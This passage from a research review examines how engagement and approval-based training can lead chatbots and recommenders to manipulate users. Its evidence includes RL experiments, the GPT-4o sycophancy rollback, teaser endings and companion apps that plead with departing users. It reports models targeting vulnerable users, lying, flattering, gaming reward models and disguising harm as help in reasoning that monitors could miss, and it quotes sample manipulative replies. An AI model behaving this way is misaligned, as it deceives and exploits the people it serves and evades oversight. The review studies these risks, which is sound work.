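| Therapy talk, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety examples | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Advice on risky actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

A developer relying on these scores would choose the model trained with safety examples, which looked much safer than the original but still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. The model that targeted 2% of users looked normal because nothing in the test questions suggested a vulnerable user.

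The harmful behaviour also appeared outside the kinds of conversations used in training. For instance, the model trained to give advice on risky actions also lied about bookings. The tests missed this because their questions were about other things. In a reply under the blog post, the researchers guess that adding signs of vulnerability to the test questions would reveal more.

Newer tests include such signs. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios, each with a simulated user who has specified psychological weaknesses. A judge scored each four-turn conversation on 15 manipulation strategies, such as encouraging dependency. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150. A hidden instruction sets the model's main objective in each scenario, so the scores partly reflect obedience and don't show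 what the models learned from feedback training. A developer could still run the test before and after such training. It would detect targeting only if its simulated users resembled the ones the model had learned to exploit, so it might well miss a model that targeted people who like red, for example.

### Reasons that fit the reward

Williams and colleagues also asked trained models to write out their reasoning in a section hidden from the user. This reasoning was distorted, even though the researchers had not used written reasoning in training. In one case, the model's instructions said that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully if he took methamphetamine. The model recommended the drug anyway, reasoning that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right".

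The researchers call this RL-induced motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding reasons for what one already wants to do. Models occasionally wrote openly about exploiting a user's weaknesses, but much more often they argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. Yet a trained model answered no when the researchers asked whether recommending substance use was ever excusable.

This result is hard to weigh because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produces its answer, and the model wrote nothing specific until the researchers used an extreme prompt that told it to keep questioning its own motives. Still, the result suggests that monitors who search a model's reasoning for admissions of bad intent could miss a model that consistently describes harm as help.

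### Training for sales, votes and social media

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience, using the audience's choices rather than thumbs up as the signal. The researchers told the models to stay truthful and had them write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between two versions, and the researchers trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In the method shown below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

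The win rate is how often a new simulated audience preferred the trained model's text to the original model's, so 50% means no improvement. The last two columns give the share of texts that a judge model flagged.

| Task and model | Win rate | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
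| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou emphasize the 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, or about three more posts in every hundred. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the reported figure was 78. Both models also used more populist language and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often. Llama's social media posts were the exception, becoming more popular and more accurate.

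Dishonesty explains little of the extra appeal in some of these results. Llama's misleading pitches increased by 0.32 percentage points, so even if every additional one turned a loss into a win, they would account for only a small part of its 5.9-point gain. With a simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% while its win rate hardly moved (0.08 points). Perhaps further training of any kind made that model less careful. El and Zou could test this by training another copy on randomly chosen pitches. If its misrepresentation rose just as much, audience preferences would not be the cause.

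In the one test with real people, participants were asked which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained Llama model's text in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the same rate as simulated customers. So what a model learns from a simulated audience can work on a real one. The comparison doesn't show that false claims persuaded people, since few of the descriptions contained any.

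### Does any experiment reward longer conversations?

None of these models learned to keep people talking, because none was rewarded for it. A reward based on approval can even have the opposite effect. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a model to attract "love" reactions, using real users' reactions to predict which messages would get them. Users tended to send these reactions at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained model began saying "bye!" unnecessarily, sometimes at every turn. Nobody had planned this tactic either, but it would shorten conversations.

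Other researchers have trained models over whole conversations without rewarding length. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trains a model in conversations with simulated users, and its reward is the average score that a second model gives its replies. The trained model's results on a separate evaluation improved at first and then declined, while its reward kept rising. It had learned habits that the second model scored highly, such as asking several questions at once. That habit might also prolong a conversation, but the experiment doesn't test this.

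Williams and colleagues tried rewarding results up to ten steps ahead. Training became unstable, and harm did not increase significantly compared with rewarding results one or two steps ahead. They expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, but their experiments provide no evidence about tactics that take many conversations to work, such as building dependence.

No published controlled experiment appears to reward a chatbot only for conversation length or return visits and then check for manipulation. Williams and colleagues note that Chai, which makes companion chatbots, has already described training its product for engagement.

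### Are simulated users too easy to manipulate?

The unrealistic simulations weaken this evidence. Unlike in the simulations, real booking software usually works, and people who skip their medication don't always feel good afterward. The vulnerable simulated therapy users also rewarded encouragement every time, while a real person might rate the same reply well one evening and badly the next morning.

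Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated users don't represent people in general. They argue that this matters less given the 2% result, because a small minority who rate like the simulated users would be enough for a model to learn manipulation. Such people probably exist, since some of Shi and colleagues' participants accepted or preferred manipulative replies. Other weaknesses in feedback affect all users. For example, nobody can mark down a lie before discovering it.

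This is a good answer to the claim that manipulation could never arise, but it doesn't show how often it would. A minority of real users might rate less consistently, give less feedback or be harder to recognize. By the arithmetic above, a few mistaken identifications can outweigh the gains from targeting.

Some evidence from people is consistent with the simulation results. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues think ordinary users would be easier to exploit than paid evaluators, because a chatbot usually knows nothing about the evaluator but may remember a great deal about a regular user.

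### What a test with real users would need

Williams and colleagues did not try their experiment on people because repeated deployment would be expensive and the topics raised ethical problems. A safer version could use low-stakes decisions, such as whether to finish a study session or book a film. Volunteers would agree in advance to talk to a chatbot that might mislead them, and the researchers would explain everything afterwards.

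The chatbot would need several rounds of ratings and retraining, since the tactics in the simulations developed over successive rounds. Researchers could randomly assign people to versions trained on immediate thumbs up, on return visits, or on ratings given a week later, when users would know whether their booking had gone through.

Finding a targeted tactic would also require knowing which users to examine. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable and that training raises the share of manipulative replies they receive from 1% to 5%. With one conversation per person and the usual 80% chance of detecting the change, researchers would need about 280 vulnerable people per group, which means recruiting 14,000 users per group. If they can't identify the vulnerable users, they would have to compare overall averages and detect a rise from 1% to 1.08%, which would take about 250,000 people per group.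 A questionnaire before the first conversation, asking for example how readily people follow a chatbot's advice, could therefore make the study feasible for a university.

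## Have deployed chatbots acquired hooks that their makers did not intend?

Williams and colleagues trained their chatbot on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on thumbs-up ratings from real users, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people so much.

### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so probably no one set out to produce it.

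OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, although each change had looked beneficial on its own.

A small change in the weight given to the users' signal can change which reply training favours. Suppose, with invented scores, that an honest reply gets 8 from the main signal and 5 from users, while a flattering reply gets 6 and 9. If the users' signal has 30% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher, at 7.1 to 6.9. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 7.2 to 6.8, and training begins to push the model towards flattery.

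The flattering model then did better in an A/B test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful and tested them on some of its users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of the flattering version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the daily or weekly return rate had become an important measure of success at the company.

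OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, thought that a new version called HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. Complaints began at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot said the idea had potential. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

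The two accounts differ on what OpenAI knew. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. If they are right, nobody designed the flattery, but the company released it after some of its staff had recognized it. Even that would not mean the company kept the flattery because it brought people back.

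OpenAI's teams reviewed what went into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. They had the training records, so their conclusion deserves more trust than an outsider's guess. Comparing HH with an otherwise identical model trained without users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would settle the matter, but OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

The version that OpenAI restored also suggests that the thumbs ratings were not the whole cause. That version, GG, dated from late March, before the update that introduced the ratings as a training signal. Yet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Perhaps the older forms of human feedback already favoured agreement, and the thumbs ratings made the problem worse. OpenAI went back to GG to keep its gains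 in maths, science and coding.

The A/B test also does not show that flattery brought people back. HH also had changes to its memory and fresher information, either of which could have made it more useful. The episode does show that a behaviour against the company's own rules got past both the training reward and the live test, the two stages where users' approval counted, and that a few people talking to the model noticed something the metrics did not show.

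### Teaser endings

In early 2026, ChatGPT began ending answers with curiosity hooks that resembled clickbait. MediaCat UK collected examples, including a reply about a layered haircut called a wolf cut that mentioned "one very specific mistake" stylists make without saying what it was. In mid-March, OpenAI announced an update to its GPT-5.3 Instant model that would reduce "teaser-style phrasing". TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026) quotes the release note, which lists "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…" among its examples but does not explain what caused the phrasing.

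Outsiders suspected that OpenAI wanted people to chat for longer. It had a motive, since 80% of users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in all of 2025, according to figures that MediaCat UK cites. But having a motive doesn't mean that anyone at the company acted on it, and the same is true of a learning system with an incentive.

The one detailed attempt to find the cause is a blog post, *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before every conversation. Outside developers can use many of the same models without ChatGPT's system prompt, so the blogger asked several GPT-5 models, a total of 450 times, how to rake a yard, a question that had often drawn teasers on the ChatGPT website. None of the answers contained a teaser, and neither did any of 864 answers to a broader set of questions from eight OpenAI, Google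 and Anthropic models. On the website, the teasers seemed to have appeared in several models at about the same time, and the blogger could still produce them on 16 March but not on 17 March.

Reinforcement learning changes one model at a time, while a new system prompt can change several overnight, so this timing suggests that the prompt was the cause. The timing evidence is weak, because it comes mostly from when people began complaining on Twitter. The test without a system prompt is better evidence, but only 126 of the 864 answers came from GPT-5.3, and a model that produced teasers 2% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of producing none in 126 answers.

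Even if the prompt triggered the teasers, training could have made the model prone to them. Suppose someone at OpenAI added a harmless instruction to suggest a useful next step. A model that had learned from ratings that users like intriguing offers might carry out that instruction by writing a cliffhanger, while another model might offer to make a shopping list. The blog post allows for something like this.

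Its figures also separate two habits that OpenAI's release note treats as one. Without any system prompt, GPT-5.4 mini offered to do extra work in 70.6% of its answers, GPT-5.3 in 19.0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 18.2%. So models produce the mild "If you want, I can also…" ending without a special prompt, and its frequency varies widely between models from the same company. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that variation comes from rewards for continued conversation, rewards for seeming helpful or human-written training examples.

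OpenAI apparently did not see the mild ending as a fault at first. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which OpenAI published when it launched the model on 3 March, presented a sample answer about baseball as an improvement on the previous model's. The new answer closes by offering to explain why the off-season had felt quieter than expected, and adds that this is an interesting signal about the sport's future. The previous model's answer ends with a similar offer. Staff who read such endings every day may have thought they were just polite.

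From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes this to "many small incentives" in training, one of which came from training the model's personality. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) says that investigators first linked the habit to an optional "nerdy" personality. The habit was unintended and had no obvious benefit for retention. The case makes it more believable that training could produce an unplanned hook, and it shows that a company with the records can trace such a habit. OpenAI does not seem to have published a similar account of the teasers.

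### Companions that object to goodbyes

Companion apps sell friendship or romance, and some of their chatbots protest when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six of these apps. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers judged whether each companion's reply to the goodbye was manipulative.

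| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average is 37.4% without Flourish, a wellness app included as a contrast, and about 31% with it. The goodbyes were scripted, so these figures describe what the apps tend to say, not what happened to real users. In three sets of real chat records, De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest conversations in some of the sets. The people most involved with a chatbot therefore give it the most chances to object to their leaving.

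To test whether the objections work, the researchers built a companion, Jessie, and had 1,161 people chat with it for 15 minutes. Each person then had to say goodbye, and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies copied from the apps. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the same five replies, or a plainer neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table lists both results with each tactic's frequency in the audit.

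| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 13.4% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70.0 |
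| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |

A sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, appeared in 3.2% of the manipulative replies. Some replies used more than one tactic, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

The curiosity hook was by far the most effective. People sent an average of 3.60 messages after it, compared with 0.23 after a neutral goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues say that the tactics increased engagement by up to 14 times, which is the difference between those two averages divided by 0.23. In absolute terms, the hook added about three messages and 82 seconds. That is a small gain for one evening, but a companion chatbot can use the hook every evening.

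The comparison also slightly overstates the hook's strength, because it sets "I want to say one more thing," which practically requires the other person to ask what it is, against "Goodbye and take care," which closes the conversation. An ordinary question from Jessie, such as whether the user had plans for the evening, might have drawn a message or two on its own. A control group that received such a question would show how much of the effect comes from withholding something.

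### Did people stay because they enjoyed it?

The curiosity hook apparently doesn't depend on an existing relationship with the user. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, those who received the hook after a 15-minute chat rated their curiosity at 67.7 out of 100, against 52.5 for those who received a neutral goodbye. The two groups rated their enjoyment almost identically, at 56.8 and 57.7. The results were much the same after a five-minute chat.

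This resembles the split between wanting and liking that Robinson and Berridge describe, though it involves passing curiosity rather than a craving. The questions about enjoyment also covered only whether continuing had seemed likely to be fun when the reply arrived. A person could expect no particular fun, stay out of curiosity and be glad of it afterwards. The experiment comes close to passing the benefit test, but researchers would need to ask people afterwards what they thought of the extra minutes.

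The other tactics kept people talking partly out of politeness or anger. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. In 75.4% of them the person said again that they were leaving, and in 42.8% they did so politely or otherwise softened the exit. After a companion claimed to fear being alone, one person replied, "You have been more than enough". Others responded angrily. One person, told "I exist solely for you", answered that the companion was about to stop existing. An engagement metric would count all of these messages as successes.

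*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a summary of the later work under the same title, adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a chat when they see manipulative intent behind a message. But in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are not very good at detecting the curiosity hook. His own data are slightly more encouraging, since people did rate the hook as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. However, they didn't hold it against the app and were no more inclined to quit.

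### Where the clinging comes from

De Freitas and colleagues say nobody yet knows how these replies arise. The Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) quotes De Freitas describing emotional manipulation as "a new engagement tactic", which suggests intent, but an audit of chatbot replies cannot establish what caused them. At least four explanations fit the apps' behaviour, and more than one could be true.

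One explanation is that the characters are written that way. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai offer huge numbers of them, and the researchers picked popular ones that appeared on the screen. If someone describes a character as a possessive boyfriend, the model is following instructions when he grabs the user's arm. Feedback could still play a part, because an app that displays its most-used characters prominently may favour the clingy ones, much as YouTube once favoured misleading thumbnails that video makers had designed. But character descriptions can't fully explain the results, because Replika offers each user a single companion instead of a catalogue, and it objected to 31% of goodbyes.

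The simplest explanation for the pleading is that the chatbots imitate fiction. In novels and scripts, a lover who hears "It's time for me to head out" seldom replies "Okay. That's all for now." If the pleading came only from this imitation, it would fail the selection test.

The third possibility is a product decision. Companies that sell subscriptions and advertising gain when people stay, and a single line in the system prompt could instruct a companion to discourage goodbyes. Flourish, a public benefit corporation that had no premium add-ons at the time, produced no manipulative replies. De Freitas and colleagues take this as evidence that a company's goals influence its app's behavior. But Flourish is only one app, and a chatbot playing a wellness coach has fewer jealous characters to imitate than one playing a girlfriend.

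The last explanation is selection by feedback. There is good evidence that companies use this method, but little that it produced these replies. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), by researchers at Chai, describes the company's version. They trained a second model to predict, from users' past behaviour, which replies would keep people engaged. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, and the second model rejected the ones it scored poorly. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%.

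Those gains are much larger than the fractions of a percent that video platforms report, partly because Chai started with a small and fairly dull model. The method chose replies purely for engagement, so if clinging keeps users engaged, it could have selected clingy replies without anyone at Chai asking for them and without teaching the model anything new. Suppose that a companion has learned by imitation to cling in 5% of its drafts in response to a goodbye, that it writes four drafts each time, and that the scoring model always scores a clingy one highest. Then 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of goodbyes would get a clingy answer, almost four times the rate without selection.

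Yet Chai, the app whose makers published this method, had the lowest rate of the five commercial companions. That doesn't show the method is harmless, because the audit took place about two years after the paper, the researchers reached Chai through its programming interface rather than its ordinary app, and the other companies may train on engagement without publishing anything. Much of Chai's gain could also have come from less boring replies. Still, the result counts somewhat against the view that engagement training is what makes companions clingy.

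The mix of tactics also fits this theory poorly. In the experiment, complaints about leaving early and claims of emotional need gained the fewest messages, yet they were the two most common tactics in the apps. The curiosity hook gained more than twice as many messages as any other tactic but made up only 15.5% of manipulative replies. A system that had learned what keeps people talking when they say goodbye should have used it far more. A system that had learned to bring people back the next week should also have dropped the claims of emotional need and the replies in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm, because both made people want to quit. The apps' replies look more like melodrama than the output of an optimizer. This evidence is only suggestive, because the people who talked to Jessie were strangers doing a paid task, and someone who has talked to a companion for a year may respond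 to guilt quite differently.

Outsiders could separate some of these explanations with a simple test. They could give the apps' popular character descriptions to an open model not trained on engagement, then say goodbye to it a few hundred times. If it pleaded with them to stay about as often as PolyBuzz does, the character descriptions and the model's training text would be enough to explain the pleading. If it pleaded much less, a hidden instruction or engagement training would be the likelier cause, and only the company's records could show which. Like the audit, benchmarks such as DarkBench, which scores chatbots on whether they try to befriend users in ways that might retain them, measure how common a hook is, but not whether a model learned it from users' feedback or from romance novels.

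### Hooks that take longer to work

Users who come to serious harm have often spent weeks or months with a chatbot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Many more people use ChatGPT without such a crisis, and cases found by reporters can't show how often it causes one. They do show which behaviours to worry about, including unceasing validation, which OpenAI's own feedback had encouraged.

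Researchers who studied chat logs from people in delusional spirals reported in 2026 that conversations ran more than twice as long after romantic messages. Romance may work as a hook, or people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn romantic, and the logs alone are not enough to tell which. Similarly, a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the worst mental and social outcomes among those who used ChatGPT most, but lonely people may turn to chatbots more to begin with.

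### What OpenAI says it is optimizing

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had said that it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That is an improvement if satisfaction means what people say when they look back on their conversations. If the company infers satisfaction from whether they return, training can still reward hooks, only over a longer period.

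OpenAI's public position is consistent with either reading. The company says that it does not aim to hold people's attention, and that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users get done what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. YouTube reasoned the same way about watch time in 2012. Return visits are a better measure than minutes, and tracking them would probably have exposed the companion chatbots that pretend to grab people by the arm, but it would not expose the curiosity hook, which kept people longest without making them want to leave for good.

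Commercial pressure has also worked against the safer design. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less and resisted delusional ideas more, and some users complained that they had lost a friend. In October, according to four employees who spoke to the Times, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version was not connecting with people and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. His message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. The teasers appeared a few months after that deadline. No public evidence connects them to the goal, but a team with such a target had little reason to scrutinize an ending that made people reply.

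## Can unwanted changes in users' preferences be measured and penalized?

A company can't tell from return visits and ratings whether its system has changed what people want, because people with altered tastes may return gladly and give high ratings. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed forecasting such changes before a recommender's release and training it to avoid the suspicious ones. They tested the idea on simulated users.

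### Forecasting changes from past choices

Nobody can observe a preference directly, but a platform's records contain the items it offered each person and the one the person picked. The method trains a neural network on these records. At each step, the network takes in everything a user has been offered and has chosen so far, and estimates the user's current preferences. A choice model, which is a formula for how preferences turn into choices, then converts the estimate into a probability for each item on offer:

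P(choosing x) ∝ (share of x among the items offered) × e^(β × value of x)

A higher β means the person more consistently picks the items they value. Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probabilities to the items people actually picked. To predict choices well, the network must learn how preferences change.

The researchers can then test a new recommender without exposing anyone to it. The recommender offers a list, the network and choice model simulate a pick, and the list and pick are added to the user's history before the next round. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of how users' preferences would change. For users whom an earlier recommender has already influenced, a second network estimates their original preferences from their later choices.

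Such forecasts depend on data from sufficiently varied past recommenders. Few real platforms have records like those in the simulation, which covered 10,000 users making ten choices each. Half of those records came from a recommender that offered an even mix of everything 80% of the time.

### Two standards of safe change

Carroll and colleagues name some preference changes they are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and treat large departures from these as suspect, without trying to define a harmful change. Their first baseline is the user's initial preferences, since the simplest safe shift is no change at all. The second is the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations, which they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, they would have used the preferences of someone able to see and digest everything available. No such person exists, but random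 recommendations at least remove the system's control.

Let E be the total value of the items a person picks, judged by the preferences the person has at the time. Let B₀ be the value of the same items judged by the initial preferences, and Bₙ their value judged by the natural ones. The penalized objective is

E + w₀B₀ + wₙBₙ

where the weights w₀ and wₙ set how much each baseline counts. This is equivalent to subtracting a penalty for the distances E − B₀ and E − Bₙ. For example, subtracting a third of each distance from E leaves (E + B₀ + Bₙ)/3, which ranks recommenders in the same way as the equal weights used in the experiments.

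### The simulation

Preferences and items are represented as directions on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference, so it ranges from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for an opposite item. Users start at around 130°. The researchers made β, which sets how strongly users favor items they value more, peak at 1 for users at 80° and at 4 for users at 270°. If offered an even mix of items, a user at 80° would get an average value of about 0.45 per pick, compared with about 0.86 for a user at 270°. The recommender therefore gains if it can move users' preferences toward 270°, as on the news site whose readers became easier to predict.

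A recommender can shift the simulated users' preferences because these users expect future lists to resemble recent ones, and they drift towards tastes that such lists would satisfy. Under random recommendations, most users' preferences drifted towards an angle of 80°. The myopic recommender moved some users' preferences in the opposite direction. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0.99 concentrated preferences in one narrow region far from where they had started.

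Suppose a recommender has moved someone's preferences from 130° to 270°, while random recommendations would have moved them to 80°. It now shows an item that perfectly matches the current preferences. The item is worth 1 by the current preferences, −0.77 by the initial ones and −0.98 by the natural ones at 80°, for a total of −0.75. If the recommender had left the preferences at 130° and shown a matching item, the total would have been 1 + 1 + 0.64 = 2.64.

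The table shows the results when the researchers trained and evaluated the recommenders with full knowledge of how users change. Some totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts because of rounding.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
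| RL, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Unpenalized RL produced the most engagement, but with items that, on average, had no value to users under their original preferences. The penalty largely stopped the system from recommending such items, even though the users and the learning method stayed the same. This result satisfies the selection test, at least for simulated users. The penalized recommender's high sum is weaker evidence that it served people better, because the researchers trained it to maximize that sum.

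Penalized RL produced 30% less engagement than unpenalized RL (5.28 versus 7.49), a loss Carroll and colleagues call slight. Kuaishou reported a 0.45% gain in app openings as a success, so a company already using long-horizon RL would be unlikely to accept a 30% loss of engagement voluntarily. A company with a myopic recommender would lose about 8% by switching to penalized RL.

### When the company has to estimate

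A real company wouldn't know how its users change, so the researchers repeated the RL training using only the network's simulated users. They then evaluated the results against both the network's estimates and the true users.

| RL recommender | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalized | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalized recommender did almost as well as the one trained with full knowledge. The estimates also ranked the two recommenders correctly, but the network estimated the manipulative one's score by natural preferences at +1.48, when it was actually −1.83. So a company could use such forecasts to choose between two candidates, but it would be unwise to approve a recommender just because its estimated scores were positive.

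### What the penalty can't distinguish

The method depends on the choice model, because many combinations of preference and consistency can explain the same clicks. Someone who usually picks car crashes may like them a little and choose consistently, or like them a lot and choose erratically. Carroll and colleagues still got good estimates with a moderately wrong choice model, though larger errors in the model made the estimates less accurate. Such errors also tend to make the network worse at predicting choices, which a company can measure.

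The formula assumes that people tend to pick what they value, which is a more serious problem for detecting compulsion. It would count someone who keeps watching videos they don't enjoy as valuing them. Carroll and colleagues concede that by "preferences" they mean only whatever produces behaviour at the moment. The simulated users also had to pick something every time and could never leave, so the experiment could not show a system keeping people on it for longer. Some tactics, such as curiosity hooks, also work without changing what people like.

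The researchers also built an environment that rewards manipulation, as they acknowledge. They showed that a penalty can suppress manipulation when there is an incentive for it, but not how strong that incentive is on real platforms.

Random recommendations are an odd baseline for how preferences would change naturally. A random selection from a large video site would include many videos that a given viewer couldn't understand or would never choose, and few people would watch long enough to show how their tastes develop. The selection also wouldn't be neutral, because creators have already adapted their videos to the ranking. In the simulation, random recommendations moved most users' preferences well away from where they started.

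Penalizing changes in preferences can also hold back users who have learned something. Suppose that for the man who joined a video site for chess lessons and came to prefer clips of players losing their tempers, a lesson is now worth 0.2 and a clip 1, while by both baselines a lesson is worth 1 and a clip 0. With equal weights, the lesson scores 2.2 and the clip 1, so the penalized recommender would go back to showing him lessons. Now suppose a woman joined as a beginner and has become a strong player. If beginners' lessons are now worth 0.2 to her and advanced ones 1, while by both baselines they are worth 1 and 0, the scores are the same, and the recommender would keep showing her beginners' lessons. The penalty would also work against a change in someone's politics that came from a good argument.

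Two other proposals limit change directly. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) models users who move towards content they already lean towards. A recommender can please such a user almost trivially by picking any item the user initially leans towards and repeating it until the user's preferences match it. The paper instead gives an algorithm that mixes items to keep preferences roughly where they began, provided that the available items are varied enough and the system knows the initial preferences. This would protect the man but hold back the woman even more.

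*Constructive Alignment* (2026) would allow some change in users' preferences but cap it, both in total and at each step, relative to what would have happened under a reference policy. A large enough gain in engagement can outweigh a penalty but not a cap. The paper leaves the choice of reference policy to cultural and developmental context, so someone still has to decide what counts as normal. Path-specific objectives are meant to avoid that decision by giving the system no credit for reward it gains by changing the user.

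### Whose preferences should count?

Carroll, Dragan and Russell returned to the problem with two other colleagues in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They set aside the difficulty of measuring preferences by assuming that the designer knows exactly what a person would want in every state of mind, and asked what a system should then maximize.

In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them and rates the first showing −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later showing +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after two showings and positive after three. Before the first showing, Bob would want the system never to show him such material, even if he became a believer, but once he is a believer he would want the system always to show it. No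 policy is best by both sets of preferences, and the paper calls such cases normatively ambiguous.

The paper compares eight possible objectives:

| Preferences that count | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Permits any influence the person later approves of |
| Those the person had at the start | Can lock people into old views, or push them into a life they come to dislike |
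| Those the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still reward influence |
| Those at each moment, with a ban on altering how preferences develop | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| Those at the present moment only, ignoring the future | Still allows quick tricks such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
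| One set that the designer picks as correct | Someone must pick it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| All those the person could come to have, none of which may do worse than if the system did nothing | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

A system that serves only a person's initial preferences, as in the third row, can still have a reason to change them. For example, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it and would hate it if he became one. A system loyal to his initial preferences would urge him into poetry and keep him there in misery. Serving the preferences he would have developed naturally doesn't solve this, because Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone.

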